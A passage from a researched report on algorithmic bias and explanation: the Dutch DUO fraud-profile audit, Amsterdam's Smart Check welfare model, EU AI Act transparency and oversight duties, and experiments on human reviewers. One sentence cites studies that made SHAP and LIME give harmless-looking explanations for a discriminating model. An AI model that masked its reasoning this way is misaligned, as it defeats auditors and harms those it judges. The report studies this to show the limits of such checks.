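The profile accounts for only part of the difference in visits. Among students it rated high risk, staff selected those with a non-European background 5.5 times as often as those of Dutch origin. Staff had instructions to leave out student houses and to consider whether students were registered with relatives, whether the address was crowded and how far it was from their parents. The profile already included distance from the parents, so this factor counted twice, as Algorithm Audit's first report had found. Students with the same postcode as their parents had risk scores 3.7 times the average but were 8.3 times as likely as average to get a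 visit. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, but it did not investigate how the bias at this stage arose.

So even a perfect explanation of the profile would have explained the factor of 2.0 but not most of the 6.2. An auditor who asks for an explanation of "the algorithm" can easily miss the part of the process that causes most of the harm.

It is harder still with a model that needs a post-hoc explanation. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, review experiments in which researchers deliberately made SHAP and LIME produce harmless-looking explanations for a model that discriminated. They conclude that such methods cannot certify that a model's reasoning is fair. DUO's points table, like SCHUFA's, did not carry this risk because it needed no post-hoc explanation.

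### Judging whether it was justified

EU law allows a rule that disadvantages a protected group if the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Preventing grant fraud is a legitimate aim, and DUO had strong figures in its favour. In 2014 its selection process found misuse in 38.9 per cent of cases, while checks on a random sample found it in 3.6 per cent.

That figure covers the whole process, but each criterion has to be justified. Algorithm Audit tested the criteria on two random samples, of 387 students in 2014 and 293 in 2017. It found that some distances were consistently linked to misuse, but it did not find enough evidence of a link for education or age. The ministry adds that distance was informative only for students in higher education, although almost all new recipients after 2015 were vocational students.

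The samples were too small to show much about whether the criteria worked. At these rates they contained about 14 and 11 cases of misuse. DUO would have needed about 750 randomly chosen students in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting, with the usual statistical test, that one group cheated twice as often as the other (6 per cent instead of 3). The criteria may therefore have had some value that the samples did not show. But DUO had used them for over a decade without finding out whether they worked, and the government has to justify a rule with these effects.

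Based on the figures in the table, about 60 per cent of home visits to students with a non-European background ended in a finding against the student, compared with 17 per cent of visits to other students. Algorithm Audit attributes the large number of findings in this group mainly to excessive checking. More checking can explain the number of findings, but not the higher rate per visit.

The students whom staff selected from this group may have broken the rules more often, or inspectors may have judged them more harshly. DUO lost a quarter of the cases that students took to court, and Erasmus Magazine describes some of DUO's evidence as very flimsy. The random samples were too small for Algorithm Audit to determine whether misuse was more common in one group, and it could not check the visits for bias. Explaining the profile would not have helped with either question.

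In October 2024 a court in Overijssel ruled that DUO had obtained its evidence against one student unlawfully, because the selection was indirectly discriminatory. The education ministry (OCW) expected to lose the other cases for the same reason, since the selection was neither based on validated research nor properly evaluated. DataGuidance reports that the Dutch data protection authority also found no objective justification for the risk factors and held that DUO had breached the GDPR.

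### Repayments and damages

In November 2024 the government decided to reverse every fine and repayment demand that had resulted from the profile since 2012. Erasmus Magazine's *First students to receive compensation for discrimination by DUO* (2025) puts the repayments at €47 million, or about €4,700 per student, plus €14 million for administration.

In April 2026 the government accepted that the state was liable and added damages. About 10,000 students whom DUO had penalised can get €2,000 each, and about 12,000 whom inspectors had visited without financial consequences can get €500. Anyone who suffered greater harm can ask for an individual assessment. The scheme will cost €80 million, half of it for administration, and may run until 2030. Some of the money will go to people who did cheat, because the government can no longer use its evidence against them.

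In June 2026 a state commission on discrimination went further and advised the government to stop data-driven profiling in public services altogether. The commission argued that filtering people by postcode, education or income can easily lead to unlawful distinctions, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*.

### Amsterdam's fifteen curves

Amsterdam's Smart Check should have had a better chance of working. The city wanted a model to take over the first screening of welfare applications, in which staff refer doubtful ones to an investigator. The investigator can demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people, find problems in a higher share of cases, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

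Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw published an investigation of the project in 2025. The methodology, Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, credits the city with unusual openness. The city sent the journalists the code and documents they asked for.

Smart Check was an *explainable boosting machine*, a kind of interpretable model that learns a separate curve for each input. Its basic form is

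s = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Here b is a starting value, x₁ to x₁₅ are facts about the applicant, and each f is a curve giving the amount to add or subtract for that fact. The training software builds the curves through many small corrections, one input at a time. Models of this kind can also include joint terms for pairs of inputs. The second formula turns the total into a score between 0 and 1, and Smart Check flagged applicants who scored above 0.56.

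Suppose the starting value is −0.30. An applicant's number of previous addresses adds 0.45, her last application adds 0.25, her savings subtract 0.10, and the other twelve curves cancel out. The total is 0.30, which gives a score of 0.57, so the model flags her. If the curve for addresses had added only 0.20, she would have scored 0.51 and the model would not have flagged her. An official can plot all fifteen curves and see how each fact affects the score.

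The fifteen inputs did not include sex, nationality or ethnic background. The designers knew that some inputs could be proxies for these traits, so they tested the results on actual applicants.

### The bias tests

The city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff investigated the flagged ones again without consequences for the applicants. The results for the original model depend heavily on how one measures bias:

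| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who should not have been | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures but Dutch applicants on the last, because its flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong. Such conflicts can arise outside Amsterdam too. Popoola and Sheppard cite proofs that several common fairness standards cannot all hold at once if the actual rate of problems differs between groups.

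The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch applicants, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the staff it was meant to replace, who tended to wrongly investigate women more often than men.

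Amsterdam then retrained the model on reweighted data. Suppose past investigators had found problems with 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western ones. A standard method counts each of those 60 cases as 0.83 and each of the 40 as 1.25, so that both groups total 50. Among cases without problems, it counts non-Western applicants for more and Western ones for less. Inputs that merely indicate nationality are then less useful for the model's predictions.

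This nearly eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. But full-time parents, whom the original model already wrongly flagged more often than others, did even worse under the new one.

### What happened in the pilot

From June to August 2023, the City of Amsterdam used the reweighted model on all incoming applications, with real consequences for applicants. The city's entry in the national algorithm register listed equal treatment among the advantages of the new approach.

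The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 per cent more often than men. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and investigators were barely more likely to find a problem than under the old process. In late November 2023 the city announced it was shelving the project.

The extra investigations probably happened because the scores were too high for ordinary applicants. More than half of the cases in the training data had been worth investigating, whereas staff had normally flagged only about 7 per cent of welfare recipients. The city could have compensated by raising the threshold.

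Nobody has satisfactorily explained why the bias reversed. The city had found the reweighted model fair before using it on new applicants, so the change presumably came from who applied, how staff judged the applications, or chance over a three-month pilot. Studying the fifteen curves would not have revealed the problem, because they show how the model treats an application but not which applicants it will be wrong about.

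Still, Amsterdam handled this far better than DUO did. It compared outcomes between groups before and during use, which allowed it to spot the gap and stop within months. It could have made the same comparison with a neural network. The readable model may have made the project easier to supervise and defend, but there is little sign that it made the bias easier to find.

### Testing for origin without recording it

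Data protection law complicated both audits. The GDPR restricts the use of data on ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, which auditors need to detect many kinds of discrimination. It doesn't restrict data on age and sex in this way, so discrimination on those grounds is easier to test for. Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education* explains that DUO did not collect data on origin because of these restrictions. The minister announced the investigations in July 2023, and the figures on origin arrived ten months later.

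The arrangement with Statistics Netherlands protected students well because DUO never learned anyone's origin. But it relies on a national office that already has the data and is willing to link them, which a private lender or employer could not count on. The AI Act permits the use of sensitive data for some bias tests, though Holstege and colleagues note that it is still unclear how this fits with the GDPR. This permission might not have helped with DUO's profile anyway, because the profile involved no artificial intelligence, according to Algorithm Audit.

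Amsterdam could not give its records to the journalists either, so they designed the tests, and the city ran them and returned totals for eight characteristics, including sex, age, citizenship and parenthood. Lighthouse Reports thinks this arrangement could become a template for public bodies, but it had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

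Citizenship is also a poor substitute for origin. The Dutch-born children of non-European migrants made up 12.5 per cent of grant recipients in 2014 but 32.5 per cent of the students in DUO's highest risk category. Many of them probably have Dutch nationality, so a test that compared only Dutch with non-Dutch citizens would have grouped them with the Dutch and could have missed much of the disparity.

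Holstege and colleagues propose a way to begin without sensitive data. Their software starts with all students in one cluster and splits it in two according to education, age and distance. It then keeps splitting whichever cluster has the most even mix of high-risk and other ratings, as long as the new clusters are large enough and at least one has a rate of high-risk ratings no lower than that of the cluster being split. The software sets aside a fifth of the students to check whether the differences between clusters are due to chance.

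The analysis for 2014 produced three clusters of students. In one, made up mostly of vocational students who lived near their parents, 50 per cent had a high-risk rating, compared with 3 and 19 per cent in the others. Using the national statistics, the researchers estimated that 41 per cent of this cluster had a non-European background, compared with 10 and 17 per cent in the others.

The match is encouraging, but DUO's own table already shows that vocational students living near their parents score highest. The method should be more useful for a model that nobody can read, where an auditor may not know which people the model flags most. The auditor would still need to find out who those people are.

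## What the EU AI Act requires, and for whom

Amsterdam chose to test Smart Check for bias, but the EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to check for it. The Act also divides the work of explaining these systems among several parties. The provider, which develops and sells the system, must understand it well enough to control its risks and instruct customers. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must be able to interpret its outputs and overrule them. Public authorities can inspect documents, data and sometimes code. A person affected by a decision can ask the deployer to explain it. Most of these duties start on 2 December 2027.

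An invented example from recruitment shows how the duties fit together. A software company with 400 employees has trained a model to score job applications from 0 to 100. A private logistics firm buys the system to help hire a dispatcher. The firm's recruiter sees the scores and normally interviews applicants who score at least 70. A woman who spent two years looking after a child gets 62, and the recruiter turns her down. Without the gap in her work history, she would have scored 76.

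### Whether the system is high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that normally count as high-risk, including recruitment. A provider can claim an exemption if its system poses no significant risk, for example because it only removes duplicate applications. But the exemption never covers systems that profile people, such as those that score applicants on their work history.

A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons before it sells the system, and must enter the system in an EU database. Employers in New York, by contrast, can decide privately that the city's hiring law doesn't cover them. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, kept both of the provider's duties but shortened the database entry, which no longer has to summarise the provider's reasons. Anyone who doubts those reasons therefore depends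 on an authority to ask for the full assessment.

### What the provider has to find out

Article 9 requires the software company to manage risks throughout the system's life. The company has to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the system against thresholds set in advance. The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). An obvious risk here is that the model rejects women for career gaps. The company also has to consider foreseeable misuse, such as a recruiter who works down the list of scores without opening a CV.

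Article 10 requires the company to examine its training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. If it trained the model on the decisions of recruiters who rarely hired people with career gaps, it should notice that more women than men have such gaps. New York's auditors, by contrast, only have to calculate the ratio. Neither law sets a minimum ratio, and the AI Act doesn't require the company to publish what it finds.

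As in the Dutch audits, the GDPR restricts use of the data the company needs to test for differences by ethnic origin or health. The Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. Since 27 July 2026, a new Article 4a has extended this permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems. The European Parliament and Council give the example of tools that score applications for public permits.

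The company may use sensitive data to test for bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. It must control who sees the sensitive data, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. It may not pass them to other parties. Taken literally, that could rule out using an outside auditor of the kind New York requires, although an auditor working under the company's instructions might be acceptable. The logistics firm may now run such a test too, but it is not required to. The permission does not require applicants to state their ethnic origin, so missing answers could weaken these tests, as they did New York's audits.

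Article 11 requires technical documentation, the closest thing in the Act to a global explanation. It must cover the system's general logic, the main design choices, what the model optimises and how much the different parameters matter. The documentation is for authorities and certification bodies. Small companies may use a simplified form, and the amendment extends this option to "small mid-caps", which the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) describes as firms with fewer than 750 employees and no more than €150 million in turnover. The software company could well qualify.

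Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically, so that people can trace problems later. The logs might show which version of the model scored the woman's application and when. The article does not require the logs to include the reason she got 62.

Nobody outside the company has to read this documentation before the system goes on sale. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve outside certifiers, so providers of recruitment software check their own compliance.

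### Instructions for the employer

Article 13, on transparency, sets out a duty towards deployers, although people often read it as a promise to those whom AI systems judge. The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A rejected applicant is not a deployer, so the article gives her no right to see anything.

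The logistics firm gets instructions for use, which must be complete, correct and clear. They must state what the system is for, how accurate it was in tests, and which foreseeable circumstances could put people's rights at risk. The provider must include performance for particular groups only "when appropriate", and information that helps to explain outputs only "where applicable".

The applicant still depends on these instructions indirectly, because if she asks why she got 62, the firm can answer only from what the software company has told it or built into the product. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) distinguishes the two audiences but suggests that one document could serve both. A provider would attach a card to the output of a method such as SHAP, stating in plain language what the explanation means and what its limits are.

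### The recruiter who can say no

Under Article 14, the software company must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and spot anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
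- disregard or reverse it;
- stop the system.

Article 26 puts the matching duty on the logistics firm, which must ensure that whoever oversees the system has the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The July amendment left this rule for high-risk systems unchanged but weakened a separate duty that covers all staff who work with AI. Employers previously had to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy", and now only have to support its development.

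If the recruiter could see that the career gap lowered the woman's score by 14 points, he would have a good reason to interview her anyway. The Act requires the two companies to enable him to do so, but it sets no test of whether he does. He could keep following the scores even if the software company warned him about automation bias on every screen.

*Article 26* also requires the firm to monitor the system. If the firm has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities. It must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system on them, but it need not explain how the system works. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 86, which gives the applicant her right to an explanation, sets no deadline for asking, so an applicant who waits seven months may find that the firm has lawfully deleted the record of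 her score.

### What authorities can inspect

Some deployers have to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, the duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of Annex III systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A public hospital that bought the recruitment software would have to describe how it planned to use it, who might suffer harm, how staff would oversee it, and what it would do if something went wrong, and then send the results to the authority. The logistics firm uses the same model on its applicants but has no such duty, because it is an ordinary private employer.

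Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, have much better access than the auditors in New York. Article 74 gives them full access to the provider's documentation and training, validation and test data, where they need it. According to the text reproduced by activeMind.legal, they can also get the source code, but only if it is necessary for judging whether the system complies and tests based on the data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

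The data would probably be more useful than the code in this case. The code would show how the company trained the model, but the parameters contain what the model learned about career gaps. With the data, an authority could check how past recruiters treated people with gaps and whether the company had noticed.

Equality bodies, which enforce discrimination law, can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test if the documentation they get through that authority doesn't show whether the system discriminates. The testers could then submit pairs of applications that are identical except that one has a two-year gap.

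Member states had to appoint the authorities that would use these powers by August 2025. When the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed progress after the amendment, only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had fully notified the Commission of their contact points. Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain had notified it subject to final national decisions.

### What the rejected applicant can ask for

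Article 86 is the part of the Act written for the woman who scored 62. She can ask the logistics firm, not the software company, to explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The GDPR already gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, as the court ruled in CK's case, and the two rights differ in important ways:

| | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 |
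|---|---|---|
| Which decisions | Decisions in any field with legal or similarly significant effects | Decisions with such effects that rest on a high-risk system in Annex III, except critical infrastructure, if the person considers that they harm her health, safety or fundamental rights |
| How much automation | Solely automated, including a score that determines the outcome | Any decision taken on the basis of the system's output, even if a person makes it |
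| What the explanation covers | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Which right prevails | The GDPR right, where both apply | Applies only so far as other EU law does not already provide the right |

For her, the most important difference between the two rights is how automated the decision must be. If the recruiter reads her CV and weighs the score against it, the decision isn't solely automated and the GDPR right doesn't apply. If he simply rejects everyone below 70, the score determines the outcome, and she can argue from the SCHUFA ruling that the GDPR right does apply. If the firm shows that a person made the decision, she can rely on Article 86 instead. Without that article, the firm could use this defence to avoid explaining anything.

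AlgoSoc expects the new right to explanation in Article 86 to have limited practical effect, because it covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with the GDPR. That seems right for fully automated decisions, but the article should add a good deal in recruitment, where a person usually makes the final decision.

How much it adds depends on the meaning of "main elements". The firm might send her this:

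"Our screening software gave your application 62 points out of 100. We normally interview applicants with at least 70. A recruiter looked at your application and decided not to make an exception."

The letter explains the software's role and, on a narrow reading, the main elements of the decision, but she still doesn't know about the career gap. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that "explanation" means the same in the AI Act as it does in the GDPR. If that is right, the firm would have to tell her about the gap, because she couldn't understand or challenge the result without knowing about it.

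One weakness in this argument is that the court in CK's case derived the right to an explanation from the GDPR's right to contest automated decisions, and the AI Act contains no right to contest a decision or have a person review it. But according to the Act's preamble, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. The woman has a right under other law not to suffer discrimination, and she can hardly use it if she knows only her score. BEUC's reading is therefore probably the better one, but no guidelines confirm it. BEUC has asked the EU to write some, and the Act does not require the Commission to issue guidance on Article 86.

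Enforcement is also weaker than under the GDPR. A company that violates a person's right of access can face a GDPR fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Act sets maximum fines for breaches of Article 26 but not for breaches of Article 86, so national law determines the penalty for ignoring the woman's request. If her country has a market surveillance authority, she can complain to it.

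### Whether the Act requires methods such as SHAP

No article of the Act names SHAP, LIME or any other explanation method. *Transparency and Provision of Information*, the appliedAI Institute's guide for engineers, describes such techniques as a direct way to supply the information on outputs that Article 13 calls for. Using them is sensible for anyone who sells a neural network, but the wording of the Act suggests they are not compulsory.

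The general rule in Article 13 is that deployers must be able to *interpret* a system's output. The word *explain* appears only in a later item, which covers, "where applicable", the system's capability to provide information "relevant to explain its output". Article 14 mentions "interpretation tools and methods available" only as an example of what an overseer might take into account.

To interpret a score of 62, the recruiter might need to know only that about 30 in 100 past applicants with that score turned out to be suitable, and that the score is less reliable for people who trained abroad. A provider could tell him both facts without using an explanation method, but to explain the score it would have to tell him about the 14 points for the career gap.

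But the narrow reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of Article 14, which requires that overseers be able to detect anomalies. A recruiter who sees only scores and error rates has little chance of noticing that the model lowers parents' scores. He needs some information about what the model relies on, which the provider could give him with SHAP, with a scorecard he can read, or by letting him change an application and run it again. The Act therefore seems to leave the method open but still require that overseers can detect anomalies, which is hard to achieve for a complex hiring model with error rates alone.

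Providers' instructions must be correct, so a provider that uses SHAP should presumably also state how closely the explanations match the model. An employer who passed on an explanation that did not match the model would also be giving the applicant a false account of the decision.

Some critics think explanation methods are the wrong focus. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the right to an explanation covers any evidence that helps people understand how a decision came about, not just the output of today's methods. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses credit scoring to argue that the law should demand justification instead of explanation. It objects that the GDPR's wording focuses on the algorithm and ignores the social setting of the decision. Under this approach, the logistics firm would have to justify counting a career gap against a dispatcher at all.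 SHAP could show the woman exactly how many points she lost for the gap, but not whether it should have counted.

Technical standards may narrow the dispute. Once the EU has adopted a *harmonised standard* for a requirement, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirement. If the standard on transparency recommended feature attribution, most providers would probably use it, even if the Act allows other methods. But the standards are late, and the delay was one of the main reasons for the July amendment.

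### The new dates

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply to recruitment software from 2 August 2026. Besides the missing standards, the European Parliament and Council cite missing guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities as reasons for the delay. The main dates for explanation and bias are now these:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Wider permission to use sensitive data for bias tests |
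| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, including Article 86 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

On 19 May 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, more than three months after the Act's deadline for the final version. It took comments until 23 July. It must also issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, which include the rules on data, transparency and oversight. The amendment also requires guidelines on the deployer duties in Article 26. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has meanwhile written its own *Human oversight guideline*.

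The amendment postponed three sections of Chapter III. Article 86, the right to an explanation, is in Chapter IX, so its date did not change. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives that date as 2 August 2026. On paper, the woman has therefore had this right for four months.

She may have trouble using Article 86 because it covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which makes recruitment software high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. The logistics firm could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet. She could reply that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which is part of the Act and includes recruitment.

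The firm has a better argument in Article 111. As amended, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the new date in December 2027 only if the systems' design changes significantly on or after that date. Operators include deployers such as the firm. Any recruitment system in use today was on the market before then, so on a literal reading the firm owes her no explanation under Article 86 now, and won't owe one later unless the software company significantly redesigns the product. She could object that the preamble describes this as extra time for providers to meet product requirements, which has little to do with an employer answering a letter. A court could accept either view.

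The same rule affects everyone else's duties more. The preamble confirms that if a provider lawfully sells one unit of a system before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. The software company therefore has a reason to launch before that date and avoid major changes, including ones that would make the model easier to explain. If it does, the logistics firm could still be using the system in 2031 with no duty under the Act to explain a score, whereas a public hospital using the same software would have had to comply by August 2030.

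## Experiments on human reviewers who are shown explanations

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the recruiter at the logistics firm be able to disregard the score of 62 and interview the woman anyway. Colorado's law will give human reviewers the principal factors behind a software output for the same purpose. Both laws rely on the reviewer reading the explanation, understanding it, recognizing from it when the output is wrong, and having the time and authority to overrule the output.

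The reviewer corrects an error only if all four steps succeed. If each step succeeded 80 per cent of the time, given that the ones before it had, the reviewer would correct 41 of every 100 errors (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41) and approve the other 59.

### Reading and understanding the explanation

Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) interviewed 20 finance professionals, including executives, developers and regulators, between April and November 2025 for *Trade-offs in Financial AI*. They found that whether staff trust and use an AI tool depends on how easily they can understand it. Accuracy and legal compliance took priority, though, and cost and speed limited what was practical. Interviews like these show what professionals want from explanations, but not how they use them when they are busy.

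*Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* argues that people choose strategically whether to engage with an explanation. Overreliance means agreeing with an AI when it is wrong. A recruiter with 300 applications and two hours has 24 seconds for each. If he needs a minute to work out whether the software was right to subtract 14 points for a career gap, he will usually accept the score, and it would be unfair to call him lazy. The paper also demonstrates that explanations reduce overreliance in some situations. On its account, they should help most when they make the AI's output easier to check.

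Reviewers who do read an explanation may misread it. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 Americans without specialist training to grant or deny parole in made-up cases. In one part of the experiment, a chart showed how biased the AI supposedly was against an ethnic group and how much each input contributed. After watching a short video on how to read the chart, participants correctly identified the amount of bias 65 per cent of the time and the group it disadvantaged 60 per cent of the time. Daish and colleagues call this a high degree of understanding, which seems to overstate the result. The chart also made the tool harder to use, lowering its usability score from 73 to 65 out of 100.

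### The same accuracy with fewer errors caught

Even a reviewer who understands the explanations may become worse at noticing errors, and her overall accuracy won't necessarily reveal it. Suppose an AI gives the right answer in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a reviewer accepts or overrules each answer, first without explanations and then with them:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
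| Right outputs accepted | 76 of 80 | 79 of 80 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 15 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Errors caught | 5 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Overrides that were correct | 5 of 9 (56%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| **Final decisions that were right** | **81%** | **81%** |

The explanations made the reviewer more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. She changed three fewer right answers to wrong ones but also caught three fewer errors, so her accuracy stayed at 81 per cent. An organisation that tracked only accuracy would conclude that the explanations had made no difference, and if it tracked the share of her overrides that were correct, it would think she had improved. To see the decline, it has to measure the share of all errors that she catches, which fell from 25 per cent to 10.

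The effect on accuracy depends on how good the AI is. In symbols,

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × c

where p is the share of cases the AI gets right, a is the share of right outputs the reviewer accepts, and c is the share of wrong outputs she overrules. The explanations raise a from 0.95 to 0.99 and lower c from 0.25 to 0.10. If she behaved the same way with a better or worse AI, the results would be these:

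| AI is right in | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of cases | 88% | 90% |
| 80% of cases | 81% | 81% |
| 60% of cases | 67% | 63% |

An experimenter who used the best of these models could accurately report that explanations improved decisions, even though they also made the reviewer worse at catching the AI's mistakes. The harm appears when the model gets worse, for instance because the applicants have changed since it was trained, which is when a company most needs its reviewers.

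*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, an experiment from May 2026, found that participants relied on the AI more when a language model's explanation accompanied a prediction. A substantial part of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, and participants' accuracy did not meaningfully change. They were best at telling right predictions from wrong ones when they saw only the prediction.

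### Explanations that highlight gendered words

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether explanations help people correct an AI's gender bias. They recruited 600 lay people online and showed each of them 14 short biographies. Participants decided whether each person described was a professor or a teacher, and earned a small bonus for every right answer. An AI recommended an answer each time. It was wrong about six people, labelling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

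A third of the participants saw only the recommendations. Another third also saw highlighted words from a model that relied on job-related terms such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The rest saw highlights from a model that relied on words associated with gender, such as "husband", "wife" and "dance". The two models made identical recommendations about the 14 people, so the highlights could affect participants' decisions but didn't show which model was more often right. The highlights came from LIME, and the researchers chose simple models to make sure the highlights were faithful.

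Participants were right 59.5 per cent of the time without explanations, 56.9 per cent with job-related highlights and 58.0 per cent with gendered ones. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Someone who had accepted every recommendation would have been right 57.1 per cent of the time, so participants added very little accuracy in any group.

Explanations changed which recommendations people overruled. According to *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary from the McCombs School of Business at De-Arteaga's university, people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when they saw gendered highlights than when they saw job-related ones. The extra overrides were no more accurate. Participants who rated the AI least fair overruled 52 per cent of its recommendations, compared with 31 per cent for those who rated it fairest, but seeing the AI as unfair did not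 improve the ratio of good overrides to bad ones.

The gendered highlights made the errors more equal. Without explanations, participants mistook 41 per cent of the women professors for teachers but only 22 per cent of the men professors, a gap of about 19 points. With gendered highlights, the gap fell to just under 10 points, because participants mistook fewer women professors and more men professors for teachers. They did this by distrusting the AI whenever it called a woman a teacher, whether or not she was one. Some people would still welcome the result, since it spreads the burden of being misjudged.

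The job-related highlights instead widened the gap and made the same stereotyped recommendations look reasonable. This should worry anyone relying on human oversight to catch proxies, because a career gap also looks job-related. The recruiter who sees "career gap: minus 14" may take it for a sensible reason to reject someone, and nothing on the screen would show that it counts against far more women than men.

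### Hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment for which the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, recruited hiring and lending professionals. Most participants in experiments on human reviewers are not professionals and have no connection to the decisions they make.

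In February 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany acted as job and loan applicants. The researchers measured how well they would do a job by having them add up sets of four numbers for five minutes. They measured how well the applicants would repay a loan by lending them 100 units of play money, worth €4.30, which the applicants invested to get back 300. The applicants could return any amount of the 300. On average, they got 61 sums right and returned 108 units.

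The researchers then trained models to predict which applicants would be in the top 30 per cent. A "fair" model for each task used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" model also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

That summer, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one applicant from each. 460 of them decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 from a generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had performed. Those with AI advice saw an overall grade for each applicant and a grade for every characteristic, based on LIME. One example of the generic model's advice has two plus signs next to "Male" and two minus signs next to "Female". The researchers also told these professionals outright that relying on the generic system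 might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, but they did not follow either blindly. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always taking the AI's advice.

That modest influence changed who got the jobs and loans. Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With the generic AI, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians. Their own stated preferences affected decisions about as much with either AI as without one, so the fair system didn't stop people from acting on their prejudices. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, concludes that human oversight alone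 is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. DUO's staff in the Netherlands likewise added to the bias of the risk profile they were supposed to filter.

The experiment can't show whether the explanations themselves helped or hurt, because everyone who received AI advice also saw explanations. Revealing the prediction and the explanation in separate stages, as *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) does, would have distinguished their effects.

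But the study does show a gap in the reasoning behind oversight rules. The researchers had told these professionals about the bias and left them free to choose either applicant, but the professionals also had to want to correct it. In interviews afterwards, 13 of them said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. The generic model also predicted repayment better, with an accuracy of 92 per cent against 85 for the fair one (both figures may be too high, since the researchers did not use a separate test set). Someone whose pay depends on results has an incentive to use a discriminatory model that predicts well, and an explanation does not remove that incentive.

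### Where explanations have improved decisions

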